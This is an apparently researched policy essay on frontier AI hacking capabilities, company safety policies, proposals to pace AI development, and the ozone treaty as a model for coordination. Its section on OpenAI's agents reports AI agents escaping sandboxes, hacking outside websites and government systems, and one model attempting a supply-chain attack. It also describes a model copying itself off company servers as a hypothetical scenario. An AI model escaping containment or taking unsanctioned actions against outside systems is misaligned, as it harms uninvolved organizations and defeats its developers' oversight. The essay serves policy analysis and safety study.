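The restriction lasted nine weeks, until Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public on June 9. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (June 2026) describes safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model.

By then, a competitor already had a model with comparable skills. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that tests frontier models, had found that GPT-5.5 could complete its simulated attack on a small company network, which only Mythos Preview had done before. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI thinks that hacking ability is increasingly a by-product of general progress in programming and in working without supervision. If AISI is right, it isn't enough for a company to decide not to build a model that can hack. It would also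 have to hold back the programming skills that its customers pay for, or control what people do with the finished model.

AISI then built a much harder test, called Zero Energy. This simulated company network had stronger defenses, and its designers had planted no way in. It took five months to build, as Constantin (2026) recounts in *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. On December 1, AISI published results for three OpenAI models:

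| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

AISI's chief executive wrote that the institute had "expected this range to hold for a lot longer". AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that in April, no model had done more than break into a small, weakly defended network of this kind from start to finish.

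The test was easier than a real attack in several ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking, so members of the public would not get the same help. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. Every run attacked the same network, so the results are good evidence of reliability but not of how many other networks the model could break into. When the testing company Irregular tried GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware, the model solved 39 percent of the challenges rated hard, up from 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, it solved none in the top category.

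OpenAI relies on safeguards rather than limiting the model to a short list of users. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reports that the model refused 91.5 percent of attempts to trick it into helping with prohibited hacking, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, so about one attempt in twelve still worked. OpenAI also watches accounts it considers risky and can tighten the rules for them, because the model runs on servers it controls.

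Nobody has that control over a model with published weights. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3 and said it would publish the weights within days. Before the release, AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI (2026), tested the model's hacking skills. Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models at hacking but ahead of China's GLM-5.2, which also has open weights. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks (The Decoder, *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*). The test gave the two governments a warning, but they had no authority over a Chinese company, and Moonshot released the weights as planned (The Decoder, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure*, 2026).

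Moonshot was more careful with the next version, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on October 23 after removing material about cyberattacks from the training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026) reports that this cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent. The previous model had scored 33 percent, so Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the possible improvement.

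That was a real sacrifice, because security professionals want a model with these skills and customers compare models by their scores. No treaty required Moonshot to make that sacrifice. But most of the improvement remained, as one would expect if hacking ability comes largely from general programming skill. Removing much more of the improvement might have made the model worse at ordinary programming, and rivals who didn't do the same would have gained customers.

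The weights became public on November 4, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). Anthropic can withdraw a user's access to Mythos, and OpenAI can close an account, but Moonshot can't recall a file that people have copied onto their own machines. If somebody finds a way to restore the missing skills with further training, every existing copy becomes more dangerous. AISI found a similar weakness in open-weight protein models, where filtering the training data was an effective safeguard but did not necessarily survive further training.

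It is hard to say whether Moonshot defected. It departed from the leading American companies' practice of keeping their strongest models on their own servers, but it showed some restraint by limiting what Kimi learned. Anthropic instead limited who could use Mythos Preview, and OpenAI limited what Astra would do for its users. Attackers can choose the least restricted model, so one company's restrictions fully protect the world only until someone publishes an equally capable model with weaker ones.

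In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, AISI found that open models matched closed ones released 4 to 7 months earlier, a narrower gap than the 6 to 10 months it had measured through most of 2025. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights in early November, seven months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. That timing fits AISI's range but may mean little. AISI (2026) warned that past gaps don't predict whether open models will reproduce the latest jumps, and one test score can't settle whether Kimi is as capable as Mythos Preview. Still, a lag of months means Anthropic's restraint could only delay the spread of hacking skills, and defenders had to use that time to repair their software.

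### OpenAI's agents reach outside systems

A model can also harm outsiders without being asked to attack them. In 2026, OpenAI's AI agents, models that carry out long tasks by themselves, got into other people's systems. After agents attacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, OpenAI tightened its security. In September, agents again escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain them. OpenAI then paused training for a second time, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*.

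The affected outsiders were scattered across several countries, and OpenAI was not always the first to reveal what had happened:

- Early in September, the news agency Reuters revealed that agents had hijacked a German wiki forum. OpenAI had not disclosed this, according to MacDonald (2026), in *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*.
- On September 24, Nolan (2026), in *Report reveals yet more cases of OpenAI's 'rogue AI' agents hacking websites*, described outside researchers' evidence of undisclosed attacks on Australian government sites and the University of New Mexico.
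- The next day, OpenAI itself disclosed that its agents had interacted with several US government websites in unexpected ways, as Global News' *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites* (2026) recounts. They had obtained some data from them, CBS News reported in *OpenAI reveals its agents accessed some U.S. government website data* (2026).
- By September 26, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organizations, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026).

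In October, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents, involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them critical but took months to discover or disclose them, as Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*. The threat of retaliation could sustain restraint in a repeated race, but it is weaker when a developer can take months to notice or report what its own agents have done.

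OpenAI chose how much containment to build before running such capable agents, though it did not choose to attack these organizations. Other people bore part of the risk, which is an externality. A university in New Mexico had no part in the decision and no share in whatever OpenAI gained by moving quickly.

Some of the harm fell on OpenAI. It lost training time during two pauses, had to trace the agents' activity and warn more than 100 organizations, and came under public scrutiny. Agents also leaked 53 images from its own ChatGPT users, according to a Fortune headline of September 25. These harms gave OpenAI a reason to improve its security, and it did so after the Hugging Face attack. But the improvements did not prevent the next escape, and the prospect of another pause had not led OpenAI to find the problem in time.

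Models from Google, Anthropic and Meta also reached real systems during security tests over the summer, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords and keys, as Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*. During a routine AISI test, agents took "sustained, unsanctioned action" against real people and organizations. AISI later examined why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software or services that others rely on. Inspectors who check dangerous models can cause the kind of accident they are trying to prevent, so they need strong containment too.

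### More repairs, and then more attacks

The same skills help defenders, and no global catastrophe has followed the spread of these models. Software makers released fixes at record rates over the summer. The head of the NCSC said in a speech that the Linux kernel project alone fixed more than a thousand flaws in October (Martin, 2026, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). Until early November, experts had seen no matching rise in attacks.

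On November 24, however, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that criminals were combining security-testing software with cheap open models, or with illegally resold access to other models. AI made their attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent. The rise began before Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, so that model cannot have started it, though earlier open models may have contributed.

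No catastrophe has occurred, which is evidence against the most alarming predictions, but only eight months have passed since April, and the companies with the strongest models kept safeguards on them for most users. China's top intelligence official has voiced concerns similar to those of Western agencies, and such models have prompted talks between Washington and Beijing.

The NCSC's findings also support an objection to the commons argument, which is that security is partly a private good. The weaknesses attackers were using were all already known, so an organization that installs security updates promptly and keeps its passwords secure can protect itself against many of these attacks, whatever AI companies do.

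But organizations depend on the people who maintain shared software, whom they mostly don't employ. Every report of a flaw, true or false, takes up some of those maintainers' limited time and reduces everyone's margin for error. Organizations must then install the repairs, and Dave Chismon of the NCSC argues that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker loses little if an automated attack fails, whereas a hospital that lets an AI agent change its systems unsupervised may have to cancel operations if the agent makes a mistake. A small hospital with no security staff is likely to install repairs late, and it had no say in when any of these models were released.

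## Company safety promises and the plans to slow down together

For most of the past three years, the limits on what an American developer could train or release came largely from its own policies. Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones within months. All three companies also wrote down what they might do if a rival were less careful, so the policies give some idea of how far each would hold back if others did not.

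### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set capability thresholds, such as the ability to help someone with basic technical training make a biological weapon, and matched them to levels of safeguards. If a model crossed a threshold before the safeguards were ready, Anthropic would first try a stopgap, such as blocking some of the model's answers. If no stopgap was good enough, it would withdraw the model from use or, where the danger was theft, delete the weights. It would also pause training on any equally capable model until that model's security met the standard.

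In a footnote, Anthropic said it might lower its own requirements if another developer passed a threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, and this seriously endangered the world. It reasoned that it would then add little to the risk. If it did lower them, it would publicly acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate.

That reasoning works better for criminal misuse than for the danger that a company loses control of its own model. A criminal who can already use one unguarded model gains little from a second, but a second careless company adds almost as much risk of losing control as the first.

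Anthropic dropped the promise to pause in February 2026. Semafor reported that one executive told TIME it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic blames a "collective action problem" in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July. If one developer stopped to install safeguards while others went on without them, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet but looked likely enough to prepare for, which means it loosened its promise before any rival forced it to.

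Anthropic (2026) gave further reasons when it announced the change. Its tests often couldn't settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended. The US government had meanwhile shifted its focus toward competitiveness and growth. Anthropic also said that one company might be unable to build some of the later safeguards, citing a RAND report that called security against the most capable governments' top-priority operations "currently not possible".

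The policy now contains two lists, one of safeguards that Anthropic plans to adopt whatever others do and a more demanding one that it recommends to the whole industry. It promises to delay development for the sake of the demanding list in only two situations, both involving what it calls a "highly capable" model:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
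- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, has contained that risk. It will then delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.

Neither covers a close rival with weak safeguards, the situation that makes a race dangerous. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, and in April Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to do so, but it is not obliged to pause in those cases.

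One would expect a player in an assurance game to promise to match careful rivals, but Anthropic's promise sets a very high standard of proof. In the invented race, a developer facing a loss of 100 needed to be only 63 percent sure that its rival would be careful. Anthropic requires strong evidence that all of its rivals are careful, so one careless company out of five would release it from the promise.

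Under Anthropic's rewritten safety policy, rivals can learn more about the company's precautions than before, but they can no longer count on it to stop. Anthropic now publishes regular reports on the risks of its models, brings in outside reviewers in some circumstances and shows the unredacted reports to at least 200 employees. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call the rewrite the policy's most significant update yet.

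### The clauses at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI had added its own clause about competitors in April 2025. Its *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before release for a model with "High" ability in a dangerous field, and also during development for one with "Critical" ability. OpenAI may adjust these requirements if it can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released such a system without comparable safeguards. Much as Anthropic did, OpenAI argued that a careless release raises the risk for everyone and limits how much its own precautions can reduce it. Fortune (2025) noted that OpenAI had previously ruled out releasing any model that posed more than a "medium risk".

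OpenAI attached three conditions: the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, OpenAI must announce it, and its safeguards must stay more protective than the other developer's. If two companies both followed the last rule, neither could cite the other to justify safeguards weaker than the other's. But a third company without such a rule could still lead both to weaken their safeguards to just above its own level. Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose safeguards did not stop it from helping with attacks, suggests that such companies exist, though the model may not have been capable enough to trigger the clause.

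The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* has the loosest wording. The company wrote that some precautions lose much of their value to society unless all relevant developers take them. It presented these precautions as recommendations to the industry and said its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones.

| Policy | What loosens the company's obligations | What it still has to do |
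|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | A rival reaches a dangerous threshold without equivalent safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk and press for regulation |
| Anthropic, 2026 | It has no clear lead, and no strong evidence that all close rivals are careful | Keep to its own planned safeguards and publish risk reports |
| OpenAI, 2025 | It confirms that a rival has a dangerous system without comparable safeguards | Announce the change, stay more protective than the rival and not meaningfully increase overall risk |
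| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Other developers do not adopt similar protocols | The clause names no further duty |

In each case, the company itself decides whether its rivals have been careless enough, and it profits from deciding that they have.

Companies sometimes pause on their own. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. The company also put its largest planned training run on hold. Its agents had recently attacked Hugging Face, and it suspected that its next model, Astra, had reached the Critical level in hacking. OpenAI tightened its sandboxes and began to monitor far more of its training, which took roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the activity being monitored. On September 1, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating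 and described the stronger safeguards it would use when releasing the model.

OpenAI had strong reasons of its own to stop, since its systems had failed, and two weeks gives a rival little time to get ahead. We can therefore learn little from the episode about whether a company would stop for a year. The episode also shows how soon a developer's models can outpace its policy. In 2025, OpenAI had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. By August 7, 2026, it thought Astra might be Critical, and it was still planning the update.

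### What the policies leave out

All these policies aim mainly to prevent a disaster. In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (March 2026), Mengesha considers what happens if prevention fails. Suppose a model copies itself off a company's servers but cannot improve itself further. The company may have a plan, but the cloud providers, rival developers and governments whose help it would need have not seen the plan, and may be discussing such an event for the first time while it happens.

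Mengesha's argument is conceptual and draws on nuclear safety, pandemic preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure. Governments in those fields agreed in advance on who must be told and how fast. The International Health Regulations, for example, set deadlines for reporting outbreaks, and the nuclear field has a standard scale for rating accidents. Preparing in this way is another public good, so companies do too little of it. They also have a reason to keep their plans vague, because a precise plan limits their managers' choices.

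Mengesha also cites experiments modeled on climate change, in which players had to pool enough money to avoid a catastrophe. When they didn't know where the danger point was, cooperation collapsed, even among players who wanted it to succeed. AI companies face a similar problem because they disagree about how much risk is too much and can't tell what the others would do.

The proposed remedy is a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would keep a library of possible emergencies chosen by an independent panel. Developers, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would then look for gaps and conflicts between the plans. Companies with good plans could receive lighter regulation or access to public computing power, and a company that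 failed to act when its own trigger was met could forfeit a bond. Mengesha thinks worldwide coordination is unrealistic for now and would begin with national registries, groups of companies or pairs of countries such as the United States and Britain.

Nobody has tested the registry on AI, and Mengesha concedes that companies might file impressive plans they don't intend to carry out. Publishing plans would help most in an assurance game. In a prisoner's dilemma, the incentive to cooperate would have to come from the bond, which would have to be large. Mengesha says Anthropic's earlier clause was the right kind of mechanism because it was conditional and public, but that it loosened commitments. Under the registry, companies would say in advance what they would do *more* of if a rival failed.

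### From one company's pause to a common pace

By the summer of 2026, people inside the companies were asking for something stronger than separate promises from each company. On June 4, Anthropic became the first frontier developer to call for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). It had disclosed that its AI, Claude, wrote more than 80 percent of the company's code, and it warned that AI might soon build its own successors without meaningful human oversight.

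"Pacing the Frontier", an open letter to the US government, appeared on July 28 and was eventually signed by more than 1,300 people. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported that it had 1,134 signatures on the first day, all from employees of companies building frontier models, including Amodei. MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026) quotes its request for tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026) described these as tools for slowing down if that ever became necessary. The letter did not call for an immediate slowdown.

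The letter's signatories said that "intense competitive pressure" kept any one company from slowing down alone. According to the blogger thezvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and Altman told reporters that OpenAI had helped with its wording. Neither company has to slow down until governments have built the tools and agreed to use them.

Evidence of the acceleration they feared came in November. METR, an independent group that evaluates AI models, examined internal data at Anthropic and estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR thought most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. It also concluded that Anthropic's August risk report had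 understated the acceleration.

METR's work is a small trial of the kind of inspection a pacing agreement would need. METR, an outside group with access to Anthropic's internal data, saw something that the company's own report had understated, and it published its estimate within weeks. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. Rivals would want this evidence before trusting an agreement, so inspectors would probably have to see it on everyone's behalf and publish only their conclusions.

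On November 10, Anthropic said in an amended filing for its stock-market listing that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models. In the July policy, that threshold is also the intended definition of a "highly capable" model, so the two promises to delay should start to matter. But neither seems to oblige Anthropic to slow down, because it could hardly show that no competitor is close or that all its close rivals have contained the risk. OpenAI's best model roughly ties with Anthropic's on Epoch AI's benchmark index.

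### Waiting periods or limits on ability

In September, Amodei called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) but predicted that progress would still seem fast. The follow-up, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), set out principles for a law covering frontier developers. Developers would have to assess their models' risks, submit to outside tests and admit evaluators to their offices, and the government could block a training run it judged too risky. They would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

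The wait is meant to slow the loop in which each model speeds up work on its successor. Suppose a company would otherwise build a much stronger model every six months. If the wait delayed each one by a full 90 days, the company would build fewer than three new models in two years instead of four. The real effect would be smaller, because people and older models could keep working during the wait.

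On November 30, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026) reports that they suggested perplexity as the measure, an idea that came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

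Perplexity measures how well a model predicts a text, one word or piece of a word at a time. If the model gives the word that really comes next a probability of 1 in 20 every time, its perplexity is 20. If it gives a probability of 1 in 10, its perplexity is 10, so a lower number means better prediction. For a text of N words, with probabilities p₁ to p_N for the words that actually occur,

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N).

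The measure is attractive because it gives a single number, anyone with the model and the text can check it, and it doesn't run out of hard questions as a benchmark does. But it is a strange way to compare AI with people. Shlegeris and colleagues (2022), in *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction*, found that even fairly small models of the time beat people at this task, although those models could do the jobs of very few people.

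Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own perplexity figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that the measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Suppose a model gives the right next word a probability of 60 percent each time, for a perplexity of about 1.7. An engineer could flatten its probabilities so that the right word gets only 40 percent but is still the model's first choice. The perplexity would rise to 2.5, which makes the model look weaker, but its answers would be identical if it always picks its first choice.

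Kaplan also warned that a limit on perplexity would push developers toward more reinforcement learning. That training can make a model much better at programming or hacking without making it any better at predicting ordinary text, so a model could stay within the limit while its dangerous abilities kept growing. Tests of those abilities would be harder to evade, though they are slower to run and, as Anthropic found with biology, often inconclusive.

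| Proposal | Who must agree | What inspectors would measure | What happens to a company that does not comply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mengesha's registry | A public authority and those who file plans | Whether each party acts on its own plan | It could forfeit a bond or lose other benefits |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | The US government, then other countries | Still to be worked out | Still to be worked out |
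| Amodei's November plan | Congress and the president | Risks found through tests and by resident evaluators | The government could block its training |
| Altman and Brockman's limits | The frontier developers | Perplexity, as a suggestion | Without a law, the others could do little except stop holding back too |

The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill in Congress with one Republican backer, goes further than Amodei's plan in one respect, because it would let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Most of the bill's measures would take 18 months to start, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026).

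### Capture and cartels

The heads of rival companies had supported Amodei's September call, but the detailed plan met a "chilly reception" outside Anthropic, according to Terry (2026) in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry's leading companies shape the rules to suit themselves (Axios, *AI leaders beg*, December 2026). Karpf (2026) had raised a related objection in September, in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* Karpf agrees that an unregulated race is a recipe for the worst outcomes, but doesn't think the industry should police itself, least of all under the guidance of the company that is winning.

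The charge of capture fits some of these measures better than others. A 90-day wait for everyone would preserve the leader's lead, while a limit on ability would bind the leader first and let the others catch up. If Karpf is right that Anthropic is ahead of OpenAI, each company has proposed the kind of rule that suits its position. That doesn't make either company insincere, but it is a good reason to let someone else choose the rule. Outside testing and the power to block training look less like capture, since they would most affect the companies building the strongest models. Small developers would have a legitimate complaint if the same duties applied to them.

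Altman and Brockman's limits face a legal obstacle if developers adopt them privately. The Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, forbids competitors to agree on unreasonable restraints of trade, and a pact to hold back better products closely resembles one to limit output. Good intentions are a weak defense, as *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) showed. An engineers' association argued that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe work, but the Supreme Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous.

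Antitrust law has a sensible purpose here. In 1969, the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of agreeing to hold back the development of pollution controls, and the companies settled. A pact on the pace of research can also delay safety improvements, and outsiders may not be able to tell whether it is doing so. However, companies may lobby together for a law that requires a slowdown, and obeying that law would not be a conspiracy. Antitrust law is therefore a reason to put the government in charge of any slowdown, which would also answer part of Karpf's objection.

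### Could American companies slow down without China?

The first threat to an agreement among American companies is their own incentive to break it. Axios reports that roughly 40 percent of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI, so investors would put heavy pressure on any company that seemed to be falling behind. The companies also have stronger models than the ones they have released, and Fudenberg and Koh showed that hidden progress makes pacing fragile. Resident evaluators and a government able to stop a training run could deal with much of this, because there are only a few companies to watch and all of them are subject to American law.

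American companies and officials fear that slowing down alone would give China the lead, according to Axios. AISI estimates that open models trail closed ones by 4 to 7 months in hacking, which gives a rough idea of the time available. If the American lead is five months and each waiting period shortens it by two and a half, two waits would use it up, assuming the companies behind kept their old pace.

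If the leading AI companies slowed down, their followers might slow down too. Followers learn from what leaders publish, and some train their models on the outputs of stronger ones, a method called distillation. Slower progress by the leaders would give them less to copy. The lead would then shrink more slowly than it would if followers kept their current pace, though nobody knows by how much. Once a Chinese company caught up, slowing the leaders would no longer slow it in this way.

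Chinese officials also have reason to ask whether a slowdown would protect the American lead. Anthropic has argued that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive advantage, and Amodei warned in his September essay that not building AI could leave it in the hands of "authoritarian powers". A waiting period proposed by Anthropic would preserve that advantage if every country observed it. China might at first find a limit on models' abilities easier to accept, because American models would reach it sooner.

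Chinese companies have accepted some restraint. *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* (Singer, 2025) describes the safety commitments that seventeen of them signed in December 2024. Moonshot also gave up some of Kimi's hacking ability without a treaty requiring it. Neither step was a promise to develop AI more slowly, but both make it harder to argue that Chinese developers would ignore every safety measure, which is the assumption behind much of the American case for racing.

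An American slowdown could therefore hold for months, perhaps longer, but probably not for years. A few months could still be enough to repair software or finish a set of tests. Congress could write the limit into law, much as Anthropic did in its own policy, by requiring companies to wait only while they have a clear lead. That lead would be hard to measure, because American officials can test the models that Chinese companies release but have no access to those that a company such as Moonshot has not released.

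## The ozone treaty: how a shared resource was protected

The ozone treaty is the best evidence that all countries can jointly restrict a profitable technology. It began with a small group of mostly rich countries. Others joined later, partly because the early members had raised the cost of staying out and made it inexpensive to join.

### A few producers and a worldwide loss

The ozone layer lies roughly 10 to 50 kilometers above the ground and absorbs harmful ultraviolet light (Dulguerov, Kaveri and Moreno Valero, *Expanding the Watch*, 2026). For decades, companies made chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) for refrigerators, spray cans and foam. These gases are so stable that they drift up to the ozone layer intact. Sunlight then breaks them apart and frees chlorine, which destroys ozone. The chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned of this in 1974, and in 1985 British scientists reported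 that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring.

A small number of chemical companies made nearly all the CFCs, and the American company DuPont made about a quarter. The gases spread throughout the atmosphere, so the damage reached everyone. A country that continued to produce CFCs would keep all the profit but suffer only a small part of the skin cancer and crop damage it caused.

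The 1985 Vienna Convention recognized ozone depletion as a global problem and set up cooperation on research, measurement and scientific assessment, according to the World Meteorological Organization (WMO). It required no cuts. Limits followed in the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*. Industrialized countries agreed to halve their use of five CFCs by the end of the 1990s and to freeze their use of three halons, which are gases used to fight fires. Halving CFC use would not have saved the ozone layer, but the protocol also included ways to bring in more countries and tighten the limits.

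### How the treaty changed the incentives

The protocol could take effect only after at least 11 governments had ratified it and the ratifiers accounted for two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled chemicals. A government could therefore ratify without fearing that its industry would bear the cost while most competitors carried on as before. Each player in an assurance game wants this kind of promise. The protocol took effect on January 1, 1989.

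Members also agreed to stop trading in the controlled substances with countries that stayed out. The original text, which East Germany's law gazette, the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989), reprinted, defines a country's consumption as

consumption = production + imports − exports,

with each gas weighted by how much ozone it destroys. From 1993, a member could no longer subtract exports to non-members. If it made 100 tons and sold 30 to a non-member, its consumption was 100 tons rather than 70, so the sale used up part of its own limit. A non-member that could show it was keeping to the limits anyway could escape the trade ban, which shows that the ban was aimed at free-riding.

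Poorer countries used few CFCs but expected to need many more refrigerators. The protocol gave them ten extra years to comply, but China and India still stayed out at first. They had bargaining power because their future production could have undone the cuts made elsewhere. In 1990, the members created the Multilateral Fund, through which rich countries pay the added cost of switching to other substances. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Rich and poor countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs the fund, and if it has to vote, a decision needs a majority of each group.

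Expert panels review the science, the environmental effects and the available substitutes at least every four years. Hundreds of scientists contribute to the ozone assessment, and the four co-chairs of the 2026 edition come from Britain, the United States and Rwanda, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026). Delegates therefore debate limits using the same measurements.

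The members can tighten the limits on substances already in the treaty without negotiating a new one. They try for consensus, but a two-thirds vote is enough if it includes majorities of both the richer and the poorer countries. The result binds even those who voted against it. Adding a new substance requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it, as LegaCarta's *Protocol to the 1985 Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer* notes. The members used both routes to turn a 50 percent cut in CFCs into a complete phase-out, which took effect in 1996 for rich countries and 2010 for the rest.

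All 198 possible parties, including the European Union, have now ratified the protocol. They have phased out 99.5 percent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the UN Environment Programme's Ozone Secretariat. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* cites the 2022 assessment's projection that ozone will return to 1980 levels by 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere.

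The size of the ozone hole in a single year is a poor guide to progress. WMO (2026) cites a ranking in which the 2025 hole was the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992, but the 2026 hole was the seventh largest since 1979. The Ozone Secretariat attributes the size of the 2026 hole mainly to unusually strong winds around Antarctica, which trapped cold air there.

### Why Montreal held and Kyoto did not

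No world government can force a state to join a treaty or keep to it, so a treaty has to be self-enforcing, meaning that its members must find it in their own interest to stay in and to punish those who leave. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) proves that in a prisoner's dilemma with many players, only a "small" number of countries can sustain full cooperation this way. Depending on the problem, the limit can be anywhere from fewer than three countries to 200 or more.

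An example with invented numbers shows the difficulty. Suppose there are 100 identical countries, and cutting emissions costs a country 10 but gives every country, itself included, a benefit of 3. If all of them cut, each gains 290. A country that quits while the other 99 continue gains 297. The others could threaten to stop cutting too, but each would give up 287 to punish one country, so nobody would believe the threat.

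The threat is believable only in a tiny group. Three countries cutting together would each lose 1, so if one of four members left, the other three would stop cutting. An agreement among four is therefore stable, but each member gains only 2, while the 96 outsiders each gain 12 without cutting. An agreement among 200 countries could hold for the same reason if a single departure would make it worthless to the rest, but then its members would gain little from it.

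A trade ban changes this calculation. A country that quits saves 7, the cost of 10 minus its own benefit of 3. Suppose that each member's refusal to trade costs an outsider 0.1, and ignore what the ban costs the members. An outsider facing 20 members loses 2 and still prefers to stay out, but once there are more than 70 members it loses more than 7 and prefers to join. Beyond that point, each new member adds to the loss for those still outside, so the treaty grows until every country has joined. A minimum number of members for entry into force protects those who join early, because nobody has to cut until enough countries have joined. A country that is paid more than 7 to join will do so even without a ban.

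*Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (Barrett, 2008) contrasts the ozone treaty with the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 treaty on greenhouse gases. Kyoto did none of the three things that Barrett argues a treaty must do at once: attract members, make them comply and require large cuts.

| | Montreal Protocol | Kyoto Protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to cut | Every country, with more time for poorer ones | Industrialized countries only |
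| How long the cuts last | Permanently | 2008 to 2012 in the first round |
| Help for poorer countries | A fund pays the added cost of complying | Rich countries can buy credits from individual projects |
| Cost of staying out | No trade with members in the controlled substances | None |
| Cost of missing a target | Help and warnings, then possible loss of treaty rights | A larger cut in the next round |

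Under Kyoto, a country that exceeded its limit by 100 tons was supposed to cut an extra 130 tons in the next round. But it could insist on a generous limit for that round before agreeing to take part, which made the penalty meaningless. The United States never ratified the treaty. Canada did, but its emissions in 2005 were about 30 percent above its target, and it later withdrew. By contrast, Barrett reports that Montreal's members never had to impose their trade ban, because the threat was enough. The threat was believable because a ban would also have served the members' interests by keeping CFC production from moving to countries outside the treaty.

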